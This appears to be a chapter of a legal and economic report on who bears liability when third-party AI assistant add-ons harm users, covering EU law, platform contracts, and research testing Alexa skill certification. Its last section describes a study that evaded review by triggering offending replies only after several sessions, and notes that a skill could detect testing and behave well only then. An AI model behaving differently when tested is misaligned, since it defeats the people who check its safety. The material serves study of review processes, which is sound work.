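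The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces liability rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market or first put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording had 9 December, which left products from that day covered by neither the old rules nor the new. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

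The recitals, the numbered explanations before a law's articles, treat a substantially modified product as new, even if the change comes through a software update. A phone from 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if its maker later gives the assistant abilities that the first risk assessment did not foresee and that create new dangers.

### Software as a product

Software is a product under the Directive, whether it runs on the user's phone or on a remote server. This includes software that is free to the user, if a company supplies it in the course of business. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

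A claimant has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a dangerous health chatbot is still defective even if it tells users to check everything with a doctor.

The weak point for claimants is a recital in the European Union's new product liability rules that excludes information, including the content of media files and e-books, from the meaning of "product". The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old rules in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader was hurt following the advice. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

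A platform would liken its assistant's bad answer to that column. The claimant probably has the better argument, because the software itself produces a chatbot's answer, whereas the newspaper only carried advice that a columnist wrote. The recitals also keep a manufacturer liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. But judges will have to decide, and according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), clarifying judgments are likely to take some time.

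### Manufacturers and component makers

A company counts as a manufacturer if it develops a product, has someone else design or make it, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name or trademark on it. This resembles the American apparent-manufacturer rule, but without the initial dispute over whether software is a product. Apple would be the manufacturer of Siri AI even if Google had written all of it.

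The outside team is usually the manufacturer of a component. It is liable if its component was defective and made the whole product defective, provided that the main manufacturer controlled the component's inclusion. It is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the main product's design or from the instructions it received. The main manufacturer is also liable for the defective component.

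Much therefore depends on "control", which has a wide meaning. A component is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer supplies it, or authorises or consents to someone else supplying it. In an example from the recitals, a television maker advertises a video app that buyers must download from another company's website. The television maker is liable for defects in the app alongside the app's developer. But a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid an add-on.

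Add-on stores fall between these examples. A platform is much like the television maker if it reviews an add-on, approves it and presents it as one of the assistant's abilities, but not if it publishes an open interface and lets anyone connect. This unfortunately gives platforms a reason to review less, though a platform that leaves a defective add-on available to more users as a result would still face claims under national negligence law, which the Directive does not affect.

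Liability for later changes also depends on control. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the defect came from software, or from a missing safety update, within its control. A platform that authorised an add-on will therefore find it hard to avoid liability by arguing that the developer rewrote the answers after the review.

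A platform can also be the component supplier. One example of a component in the recitals is a voice-assistant service that controls another product. If an oven maker builds in Alexa and Alexa wrongly turns the oven on, Amazon could therefore be liable alongside the oven maker.

### Stores that only list an add-on

An online marketplace that is only an intermediary between traders and consumers has lighter liability. It can be liable only if it presents the product in a way that leads an average consumer to think the platform, or a trader under its control, is the supplier. Even then, it is not liable if, within a month of an injured person's request, it names a responsible company established in the EU or the business that supplied it with the product.

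Heather Oberdorf, the dog owner whose Amazon merchant nobody could find, would have had a good claim under this rule if Amazon had appeared to be the seller. Platforms therefore have a practical reason to verify who their outside teams are and where they are established before the teams' software reaches users.

The lighter rule does not help a platform that also has another role in the supply chain. Whoever first places a non-EU company's product on the EU market is its importer, and an importer is liable as fully as the manufacturer. A store that brings an American hobbyist's chatbot to Europe could arguably be its importer, although the definition fits physical goods better than software hosted abroad.

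### Which harms count

Individuals can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and for the destruction or corruption of data they do not use for work. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

A user cannot claim under the Directive for purely financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination. Jake Moffatt, whom Air Canada's chatbot misled about a fare, would have to use contract or consumer law. A user whose assistant sent a private message to a stranger would need data protection law.

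### Evidence and presumptions

Once a claimant has shown the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. The defendant may have to compile its evidence into a new document or present it in a form that a layperson can follow. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes this as a significant change in countries where courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure.

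The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to comply, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. If the product is defective and the injury is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

Another presumption, which could matter more for AI, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and does not have to explain how the model works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

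Disclosure covers only evidence that the defendant has. A platform that keeps no transcripts, as in Apple's privacy design, could truthfully answer that it has none. The recitals allow a presumption of defect where a product lacks legally required logging, but the AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems, and an ordinary chat assistant is not one. An injured user of such an assistant would have to rely on screenshots and on the presumption for difficult cases.

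Companies also have a "development risk" defence for defects that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed. It should rarely cover an ordinary wrong answer, since developers have long known that language models produce false statements.

### Sharing the bill

When several companies are liable for the same injury, the injured person can collect the full amount from any of them. A contract cannot limit what they owe that person. A company also cannot reduce its liability by showing that an outsider, such as a hacker, contributed to the injury, but the injured person's own carelessness can reduce the award.

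The company that pays can then seek money from the others under national law. The main manufacturer loses its right to recover from the maker of a software component only if the manufacturer waived that right by contract and the software's maker was a small enterprise when it put the component on the market. A small enterprise in EU law has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Linked companies count toward these limits, so a start-up that belongs to a large group would not qualify.

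An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of the company responsible. A platform that hides its outside team may therefore extend the time in which that team can be sued. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's release.

### Countries that have and have not adopted the rules

An injured user can rely on a directive against a company only through the national law that implements it, and member states must adopt that law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August. Twelve more states had drafts, and the three furthest along, Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands, were expected to adopt them in the autumn. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly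 known progress.

In a state that misses the deadline, a user cannot sue a platform directly under the Directive. The Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a consumer could not enforce a directive against a private company if the state had not put it into national law. The user would have to rely on the state's existing law, which follows the 1985 rules and may not mention software. Judges must interpret that law in line with the new Directive as far as the national wording allows. The user might also claim compensation from the state for its delay, a right the court recognised in *Francovich* (1991). Separately, the European Commission can take the state to court.

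National laws will still differ somewhat once they are all in place. Finland will continue to deny companies the development risk defence, as the Directive permits. Finland and Sweden have proposed easier conditions for the presumption in difficult cases, though the Directive may not allow this.

### What the AI Act requires, and of whom

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies in every member state without national adoption. Most of its duties fall on the "provider". The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name or trademark. A platform that commissions an assistant and puts its brand on it is therefore the provider. Companies outside the EU have the same duties if people use their system's output in the EU.

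The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for listed purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices that need outside assessment. Their providers must, among other things, manage quality, keep documentation and have the system assessed before release.

Article 25 can shift these duties to another company in the supply chain, under the amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. A company becomes the provider if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, though a contract may allocate the duties differently. It also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies such a system, or if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk, as an outside team would by turning a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants.

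The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help its successor. The amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) specifies that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to give this help if it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. Separately, suppliers of models and other components must agree in writing with the provider of the high-risk system on the information and assistance they will give. The regulation also added fines for breaking these rules.

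Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have their own duties. They must document their models for regulators, give companies that build on the models the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the riskiest models must also test and secure them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

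Article 50 also applies to much less dangerous systems. The provider of a system meant to interact directly with people must ensure that they are told, at the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) extend this duty to agents that are merely capable of interacting with people. But Article 50 does not require the provider to say whose AI it is, so a platform can comply without its users knowing that an outsider's model produced the answer.

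The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules but left the main disclosure duty on schedule.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for systems already on the market) |
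| High-risk systems for listed purposes | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems already on the market before the last two dates are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly, except for those intended for public authorities.

A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. National authorities normally enforce the article. The European Commission's AI Office enforces it instead if the same company supplies both the assistant and its general-purpose model, or if the assistant is part of a very large online platform or search engine. A platform that replaces its own model with a licensed one may therefore come under a different regulator.

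### Wren in Lithuania

Suppose Larch, the phone company from the earlier example, sells Nadia a new phone in Vilnius in 2027. The phone's assistant, Wren, now runs on a language model that Larch licenses from Tarn, a large developer. Dosewell, a firm of twelve people, supplies an add-on that looks up drug interactions. Larch has approved the add-on and advertises it as a feature of Wren.

Nadia asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her warfarin. A bug stops Dosewell's software from finding the warning in its database, so it returns an empty result. Tarn's model turns this into a confident "yes", which Wren speaks in its own voice. Nadia ends up in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

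| | Owes Nadia under the Directive | Owes under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Larch | Full compensation, as manufacturer of the phone and Wren | As Wren's provider, disclosure that it is AI (unless obvious) and marks on its output |
| Dosewell | Full compensation, jointly with Larch, for a defective component | No disclosure to users while its software communicates only with Wren; possible high-risk duties from August 2028 |
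| Tarn | The same, but only if its model was defective and Larch's design or instructions were not to blame | Documentation for Larch and regulators, a copyright policy and a training-data summary |

Nadia can claim full compensation from Larch without knowing that the other two companies exist. The bug helps her claim because a failed database search looks like malfunctioning software rather than mere information. Naming Dosewell before the answer would have helped Larch in an American court, but it would do little under EU law, since Larch is liable for an add-on it authorised. Tarn would probably argue that Larch should have told the model what to do with an empty result.

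Dosewell's add-on may also count as a medical device because it advises patients on combining drugs. If the law required an outside assessment and Dosewell had skipped it, Nadia could ask the court to presume a defect.

After paying Nadia, Larch could seek the money from Dosewell unless Larch had waived that right. Such a waiver would bind Larch because Dosewell is small enough. If Dosewell had gone bankrupt, Larch would still owe Nadia the full amount.

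Larch might later rename the add-on Wren Health. If the add-on were a high-risk AI system by then, Article 25 would make Larch its provider from August 2028, unless their contract left the provider's duties with Dosewell. If Larch became the provider, Dosewell would have to warn it about any failure Dosewell knew of, including searches that sometimes return no results.

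## Dividing the cost between platform and outside team

A platform and an outside team normally agree in advance on an indemnity, which determines who ultimately bears a loss. Typically, the outside team must reimburse the platform for whatever it has to pay because of the team's software, and often must also pay for the platform's lawyers from the day somebody sues.

A contract between the platform and the outside team doesn't bind an injured user who never agreed to it. Suppose Larch, the phone company whose assistant misinformed Nadia about ibuprofen, owes her $2 million, and Dosewell, the small team behind the health chatbot, has promised Larch to cover such losses. Larch still has to pay Nadia itself and then try to recover the money from Dosewell. If Dosewell has no money, Larch bears the full loss.

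Users' own contract with the platform can affect them. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), for example, people who use third-party apps inside ChatGPT agree to do so at their own risk. American courts differ on how far to enforce such clauses after a physical injury, and EU product liability law overrides them.

### Who should pay

In his influential book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. That usually means charging the loss to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the least expense, even if it did nothing wrong. The charge is meant to make that party spend money on prevention whenever prevention costs less than the accidents.

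With an assistant, the cheapest cost avoider depends on the fault. If a health chatbot's database lacks a common drug, the outside team can add it in an afternoon. If the assistant sends a question about chest pain to a trivia skill, the platform can correct the routing far more easily than anyone else. If a base model invents plausible dosages for everybody who asks, hundreds of outside teams could each build a filter, but repairing the model once would probably cost less. A contract that makes the same party pay for every accident will therefore sometimes assign the cost to the wrong one.

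**The platform.** Calabresi also argued that when nobody can tell in advance who the cheapest avoider is, the loss should fall on whoever can most easily bargain with the others, since that party can pay them to fix what they can fix more cheaply. This describes a platform fairly well, because it already has a contract with every outside team, whereas a hobbyist can't realistically negotiate with Google. The platform also lends its name, which may be the only reason the user trusted the answer, and it often takes a share of the revenue. It can also insure against the loss or absorb it. Calabresi counted this as a benefit separate from prevention, because a $2 million loss that would ruin a family or a start-up would have little effect on a company the size of Amazon.

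The outside team knows its own system and is often the only party able to change it, as with ChatGPT inside Siri. If the team never pays for accidents, it has less reason to run dull tests on drug interactions, and close monitoring by the platform is expensive too. This is a strong argument for making the team bear some of the cost when it is a company like OpenAI, which has both the engineers and the money.

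Liability gives the outside team a much weaker incentive to take care when the team has few assets. Shavell (1986) analysed people and firms that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Write *x* for the cost of taking care, *p(x)* for the chance of an accident and *L* for the loss. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. But someone with assets of *y*, less than *L*, can lose only *y*. If they are strictly liable and risk-neutral, they will minimise *x + p(x)y* instead, and so take too little care.

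Suppose a team could spend $5,000 on tests that would cut the chance of a $2 million injury from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The tests would prevent $10,000 of expected harm, so somebody should run them. But a team with only $20,000 in assets can't pay more than that in damages, so the tests would reduce its expected payments by only $100, and it has no financial reason to run them.

The problem is less severe if the team pays only when it has been careless. Running the tests would then free it from liability altogether, so a team with more than $500,000 would find them worthwhile. Under strict liability, the tests only halve the risk of having to pay, so the team would need more than $1 million. This matters when drafting an indemnity, because the standard ones make the developer repay the platform whether or not the developer was careless. Like strict liability, they give poorer developers less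 incentive to run the tests.

Poor teams will not readily buy insurance either, a point that Shavell credits Calabresi with first emphasising. If the team with $20,000 bought $2 million of cover, 99 percent of the premium would pay for losses that it would never have borne. A platform can make insurance a condition of entry. In Shavell's model, compulsory full insurance produces the right amount of care if insurers can see how careful each customer is and price accordingly, but it removes the incentive to take care if they can't. An insurer could probably check that a chatbot team has a filter and has run a standard set of tests, but it would find it harder to tell whether anyone reviewed the failures.

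The platform could also admit only teams with substantial assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can shut out parties who ought to take part. The team in the example could perhaps afford a premium based on $10,000 or $20,000 of expected harm, but it could never show $2 million in assets.

The remedy that best fits an assistant is to extend liability to someone who has assets and can control the party that causes the harm. Shavell discusses this remedy for employers and parent companies, but a platform that selects, tests and can disconnect a student team's chatbot is in much the same position. The argument depends on that control, so it is weaker for a store that only lists an app.

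**The base-model developer.** Many faults begin in the base model. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, give the example of a facial recognition service that performs poorly on some groups of people. Every application that relies on the service inherits the bias. The companies that built those applications may notice nothing until one behaves strangely, and may then struggle to trace the problem because they have delegated that part of the work. Charging the developer puts the cost on the party whose single repair would improve every product built on the model.

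It would also offset an imbalance in bargaining power. As Cobbe and colleagues point out, a large provider depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may depend on the provider for its whole product. Smaller customers therefore get standard terms. If contracts alone decide who pays, the cost will tend to fall on the party least able to refuse it, and that party may be badly placed to prevent the accident.

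But the developer of a general model often does not know how others use it. It may have tested the model thoroughly on drug questions without imagining that one customer would feed it empty results from a broken database. A developer that had to pay for every such accident would probably turn away medical customers, or charge all its customers for the risks a few of them take.

Nadia's second accident, in Lithuania, seems to call for sharing the cost, since the wrong answer required both Dosewell's bug and the base model's confident guess. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues for dividing responsibility by each party's "contribution, knowledge, control, and preventive capacity", partly because some risks arise only when different companies' components interact. This rule is probably the fairest but certainly the hardest to apply.

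The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in a 1996 paper how, when "many hands" have built a computer system, it may be impossible to attribute a harm to any one of them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits her paper for machine learning. Cobbe and colleagues argue that the problem has become harder since Nissenbaum wrote, because suppliers used to hand over finished components but now often run them as services and can keep changing them. The companies involved may differ from one request to the next, and each may know little about those one or two steps away. Typically nobody controls the whole chain. Evidence on which organisations supply which others is still underdeveloped, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

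One response is to assign liability without identifying who was careless. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that the many-hands problem has already prompted arguments for strict liability or "enterprise liability", under which a business pays for the harm its operations cause regardless of who was at fault.

These positions are fairly easy to reconcile because the user and the companies do not need the same rule. The platform can compensate the user in full, and the companies can then dispute at their own expense which of them had control. EU law already works roughly this way, and companies elsewhere can agree by contract to divide the cost between themselves according to control. Standard contracts work quite differently.

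### The Alexa Prize clause

In the Alexa Prize, Amazon placed the cost on the participants with the least money. Its *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules* for the 2022–23 competition required each student entrant to "release, indemnify, and hold harmless" Amazon, its affiliates and its advertising agencies. Under the release, students gave up their own claims against these companies. Under the indemnity, they agreed to cover other people's claims, including lawyers' fees, that arose from the student's participation, related travel or "use of any socialbot". The indemnity had no upper limit and applied even if the student had not been careless.

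Read broadly, "any socialbot" includes a rival team's. But the list begins with the "entrant's participation," so the words might refer only to the entrant's own use of a socialbot. Courts tend to interpret an unclear clause against the party that drafted it. Many, including those in Washington state, whose law governs the rules, also require plain wording before they make one party pay for the other's negligence. If Amazon's own speech recognition had misheard a customer, for example, Amazon might have failed to recover its losses, though a student would have needed a lawyer to establish that.

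Amazon kept most of the control. It alone could decide which teams took part, when and how often customers reached each socialbot, and which teams to disqualify, including for any harm it decided a socialbot had caused. Teams had to host their socialbots on Amazon's cloud. Customers who asked Alexa to chat didn't learn which team's software was answering, at least until the end of the conversation.

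Amazon also received a perpetual, royalty-free licence to everything the teams developed. Another barrier in Nissenbaum's 1996 paper was "ownership without liability", in which software companies often claim the rights in a product while disclaiming its risks. The students remained the legal owners of their socialbots, but Amazon had many of the benefits of ownership and had passed the risk to the students.

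Amazon gave each team's university a research grant of $250,000, meant to support the equivalent of two full-time students and a month of the faculty advisor's salary. The indemnity clause in the rules requires an unlimited indemnity from the students but names neither the university nor the advisor. This may be partly because state law stops many American public universities from giving open-ended indemnities. The universities also signed separate documents, which could have contained their own liability terms.

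In Amazon's defence, competition rules often contain clauses like this, and nobody at Amazon can have expected to collect millions from a postgraduate. But if Amazon never expected to collect, the clause did little to make the socialbots safer, and the students had to trust Amazon not to enforce it.

### What developers and business customers accept

The students also had to accept the agreement that applies to everyone who offers an Alexa skill. In the current version, Amazon (2026) requires developers to promise that their content will not injure anyone and to cover Amazon's losses from any third-party claim relating to that content, again without a limit. Amazon's liability is capped at $100, apart from the royalties it owes. Amazon can suspend a developer immediately if it decides the developer's participation creates a risk of harm.

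Amazon is most likely to recover money through a less conspicuous term, which lets it hold back a developer's royalties while it has a claim against the developer and deduct whatever the developer owes.

The platform will often have little money to hold back from the outside team. For *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant*, Abdi, Seymour and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 developers, half of them hobbyists, and analysed 27 of the interviews. Almost none of the hobbyists had earned anything, and one developer had built skills in exchange for T-shirts and socks. A professional said Amazon's reward payments had fallen by more than 90% from their peak.

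The developers in the study by Abdi and colleagues felt that the platforms had pushed the risk onto them and given them little support. Several had found ways to reduce how much of their software the platforms' reviewers checked. This is roughly what Shavell's model predicts for people with little to lose, but the interviews can't establish that liability caused the evasion. The developers also considered the reviews arbitrary and inconsistent, which could explain the evasion on its own.

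OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), which cover apps inside ChatGPT, are similar. Developers indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims "arising from or relating to" their apps, while OpenAI's liability to them is again capped at $100. OpenAI can remove an app at any time for any reason, though the developer may appeal.

The breadth of "relating to" matters because ChatGPT often writes the sentence the user reads. Suppose an app correctly returns "do not combine these drugs" and ChatGPT drops the "not". The user's claim still relates to the app, so OpenAI could ask the developer to pay for a mistake by OpenAI's own model. A court might well refuse to make the developer pay, for the reasons that could have helped an Alexa Prize student, but the wording favours OpenAI.

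The builder of a custom GPT controls even less, since OpenAI supplies and runs the model. OpenAI nevertheless makes the builder "solely responsible" for the GPT's instructions and files, and for any output based on them. That sentence begins "As between you and OpenAI", so it does not determine either party's responsibility to the user. The section on GPTs contains no indemnity, but a GPT that calls an outside service also comes under the app terms, which contain one.

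OpenAI promises customers who build products on its models that it will cover claims that a model's output infringes somebody's intellectual property. Its service terms contain no matching promise for claims by people whom the output injures. The intellectual property promise also has six exceptions. One applies if the customer ignored or switched off safety features. Another applies if the customer modified the output or combined it with products from elsewhere, which could describe most finished products. OpenAI also states that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating health conditions, and a team like Dosewell could expect to face that disclaimer in court.

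ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that business customers must in turn cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims over the customers' use of its services. In May 2026, OpenAI narrowed this obligation by removing customers' duty to defend it against those claims.

A small team that builds an Alexa skill on an OpenAI model must therefore cover Amazon's losses from whatever the skill does, and may have to cover OpenAI's losses from how it used the model. Neither company promises to help if a user gets hurt. Bargaining power explains this outcome better than any theory about who can prevent accidents. Companies the size of Apple and Google presumably negotiate different terms.

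Guideline 4.7 of Apple's *App Review Guidelines* comes closer to Calabresi's approach. It covers apps that offer chatbots, plug-ins and other software not built into the app. The company that submits the app, here the platform, is responsible for all that software, and Apple will reject the whole app if any of it breaks the rules. The app must have a filter for objectionable material and ways to report content and block abusive users. It must also provide an index of the software it offers and restrict anything unsuitable for younger users.

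As worded, the guideline makes OpenAI responsible to Apple for every custom GPT in the ChatGPT iPhone app, even though OpenAI holds each builder solely responsible. These terms don't conflict, because each set covers only what one party owes another. Apple's approach probably gives the better incentive, because the company whose app offers the chatbots can filter and remove them, and losing its place in the App Store would hurt it far more than a hobbyist's indemnity could offset. However, removing an app doesn't compensate anyone. The guideline also applies only to apps that developers submit, so it doesn't make Apple responsible for outsiders' models that answer through Siri.

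| Terms | Who promises what | Who indemnifies whom | Cap | Who may suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: Alexa Prize, 2022–23 | Students follow the rules and release Amazon from claims | Each student indemnifies Amazon | None for students; they can recover only out-of-pocket costs from Amazon | Amazon, at its sole discretion |
| Amazon: developer agreement | Developer promises that its content will injure nobody | Developer indemnifies Amazon | None for the developer; $100 for Amazon, plus royalties due | Amazon, immediately if it sees a risk of harm |
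| OpenAI: apps in ChatGPT | Developer is solely responsible for the app | Developer indemnifies OpenAI | None for the developer; $100 for OpenAI | OpenAI, for any reason; developer may appeal |
| OpenAI: custom GPTs | Builder is solely responsible for its content and the resulting output | Builder indemnifies OpenAI if the GPT calls an outside service | As for apps, if the GPT calls an outside service | OpenAI, for any reason and without notice |
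| OpenAI: models for business customers | OpenAI stands behind output on intellectual property only, with six exceptions | OpenAI indemnifies the customer for those claims; the customer indemnifies OpenAI for claims about its use | Left to the main services agreement | Left to the main services agreement |
| Apple: guideline 4.7 | Host app's developer is responsible for every chatbot and plug-in it offers | No indemnity in the guideline | None stated | Apple, by rejecting the host app |

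### A $2 million judgment

Suppose a court orders Larch to pay Nadia $2 million, and Larch pays. Under its contract with Larch, the outside team must repay the full amount. For simplicity, suppose also that there are no legal fees and that the team has no other creditors.

If the team consists of five students with $20,000 between them, Larch can recover at most 1 percent of the cost. Even if the students lost everything they have, Larch would still bear the other $1.98 million, and pursuing them could easily cost more than it would bring in.

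If the team is instead Dosewell, which has $500,000 in the bank and an insurance policy that pays up to $3 million for such claims, Larch recovers the full $2 million. But this depends on details that are easy to overlook when signing the contract.

| Outside team | Larch recovers | Larch bears |
|---|---|---|
| Students with $20,000 and no insurance | $20,000 | $1,980,000 |
| Dosewell, with a $3 million policy | $2,000,000 | $0 |
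| Dosewell, with a $1 million policy | $1,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Dosewell, with a $3 million policy that excludes generative AI | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Dosewell, with a $3 million policy and a contract that caps the indemnity at $1 million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Dosewell's policy could realistically exclude claims arising from generative AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. Some policies also exclude liability that a company has only because it agreed to an indemnity. Larch needs to read Dosewell's policy itself, because a certificate showing the $3 million limit may not mention either exclusion.

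Nadia receives $2 million in every row, provided that Larch can pay. The differences between rows matter to her indirectly, because they affect how hard each company tries to prevent the next accident. With the students, Larch will bear about 99 percent of any loss regardless of the contract, so it has good reason to run its own tests on their chatbot. With a well-insured Dosewell, Larch can pass on the whole loss and has mainly its reputation to worry about. This weaker incentive does little harm if the likely fault is in Dosewell's database, but it is a bad result if the fault is in Larch's own routing or instructions, which Dosewell cannot change.

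Larch would do better with a narrower promise that can be kept. Dosewell could indemnify Larch for faults in the parts Dosewell controls, up to the limit of an insurance policy that covers harmful AI output. The policy would name Larch as an additional insured so that Larch could claim on it directly. Larch would pay for its own mistakes. With the students, Larch should bear the loss and buy the insurance itself. It should ask them for things they can provide, such as test results, quick repairs and an honest account of what their chatbot gets wrong.

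## Reviewing voice-assistant skills before release

A platform can test an outside team's software before releasing it to users, as Amazon does for Alexa skills in a process it calls certification. Researchers have tested the certification process by deliberately submitting skills that broke Amazon's rules and by searching the store for published skills that broke them. Most of this research dates from 2019 to 2023, before Amazon rebuilt Alexa around language models.

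### How Amazon certifies a skill

An Alexa skill has a front end and a back end. The front end lists the requests users can make, sample phrases for each, and the "slots" that capture details such as a name or a city. Amazon hosts the front end because Alexa needs it to recognise speech. The back end is the program that determines the reply, and it can run on the developer's own server.

The developer submits the skill's front end, a connection to the back end, and a store listing with a name, description and category. They also fill in a privacy and compliance form, which asks whether the skill collects personal information and whether it targets children under 13. The answers help Amazon decide which rules apply.

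Reviewers then run four tests, which Siewert (2020) described in *After pressing "submit for review"* on Amazon's developer blog. In the functional test, they check that the skill works and matches its description. In the security test, they check the connection to the back end, account linking, and the protection of sensitive steps such as payments. The voice test covers awkward moments, such as when the user stays silent or gives an answer the developer didn't plan for. In the policy test, reviewers compare the skill with Amazon's content rules.

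The testers follow a common test plan, talking to the skill in their own voices on several kinds of device. Teams in different countries may review the same skill. The developer then receives either an approval or an email listing the required changes. Amazon's *Certify and Publish Your Skill* tells developers to allow at least five business days.

Seymour, Coté and Such (2022) explain in *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* that when a skill runs on the developer's server, the reviewer can't see the back-end code and can only talk to the skill. Some replies come up only after others. A taxi skill, for example, may need an address before it will take an order, so the tester has to find each path by trial and error. An automated tester can try more paths, but it has to interpret the skill's replies. A developer could also write a skill that detects the test and gives only acceptable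 replies until it ends.

Even when the developer is honest, a skill can have too many possible answers to test them all. A skill that answers questions about pairs of drugs and covers 500 drugs has 124,750 pairs to get right. If the answer for only one pair is wrong, a tester who tries 50 pairs will almost certainly miss it.

### Catch rate and prevalence

Researchers can test a review process by submitting software that breaks the rules and measuring the share that reviewers stop, called the catch rate. They can also examine the software already on offer and measure the share that breaks the rules, called the prevalence. The two can be very different, so neither is a reliable guide to the other.

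Suppose two stores each receive 1,000 skills. In one, 50 skills break the rules and reviewers stop 40 of them, which leaves 10 bad skills among 960. In the other, 10 break the rules and reviewers stop none, which leaves 10 among 1,000. Prevalence is about 1 percent in both, although the catch rate is 80 percent in the first store and zero in the second.

A catch rate measures how well reviewers detect the violations that someone thought to plant, not how often real developers commit them. The prevalence of violations in the store is closer to the risk that users face, though a good estimate would give popular skills more weight, since hardly anyone uses most skills. But prevalence alone doesn't show whether a bad skill is in the store because reviewers missed it, the developer changed it later, or nobody acted on complaints.

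### An experiment with 615 submissions

The best evidence on how often reviews catch rule-breaking skills comes from Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*. Between April 2019 and July 2020, they submitted 234 Alexa skills and 381 "actions", the equivalent programs for Google Assistant. They designed each one to break one of 55 rules on content or privacy, and five security researchers confirmed the violations.

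The team made the violations easy to find. Some skills recited a single fact and closed, while others offered a story and asked for personal information in their first sentence.

| | Submitted | Eventually approved | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 | 0% |
| Alexa, children's | 119 | 119 | 0% |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 | 48% |
| Google, children's | 180 | 44 | 76% |

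Amazon approved 193 of the skills at the first attempt and rejected 41. The researchers then added a counter to the rejected skills so that the offending replies appeared only after, for example, the fifth session, and resubmitted them. Amazon approved 38 on the second attempt and the remaining three later. The review therefore stopped 18 percent of the skills at first, but a developer who kept resubmitting could get all of them approved. Even the 18 percent overstates how often the review caught offending replies, because nine of the 41 rejections were for faults in the user interface.

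Google stopped 61 percent overall, despite the same trick. It rejected all 24 children's actions that contained material unsuitable for all ages. But it approved 12 of the 13 actions that made false or misleading medical claims, and Amazon approved all five such skills. For anyone worried about a chatbot like Dosewell's, these few medical cases are more relevant than the overall rates.

They also show how much an overall catch rate depends on which violations are planted. If the researchers had planted more medical claims and fewer unsuitable children's stories, Google's rate would have been lower. Some of Google's rejections may also have had little to do with the planted violation. The researchers put a spoken warning before the most offensive material, and Google rejected some of these actions because they appeared to be tests. Neither point comes close to explaining the gap between the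 two companies.

An experiment like this can harm reviewers and the public. The university's ethics board approved the study, and the researchers sought a waiver of consent from the reviewers because telling them would have spoiled the test. Once a skill passed review, the researchers removed the offending content but left a harmless version in the store for a few days to see whether anyone used it. They deleted any data they had collected. According to usage records, no member of the public encountered the offending content, but people did enable a few of the skills, so exposure was a real risk.

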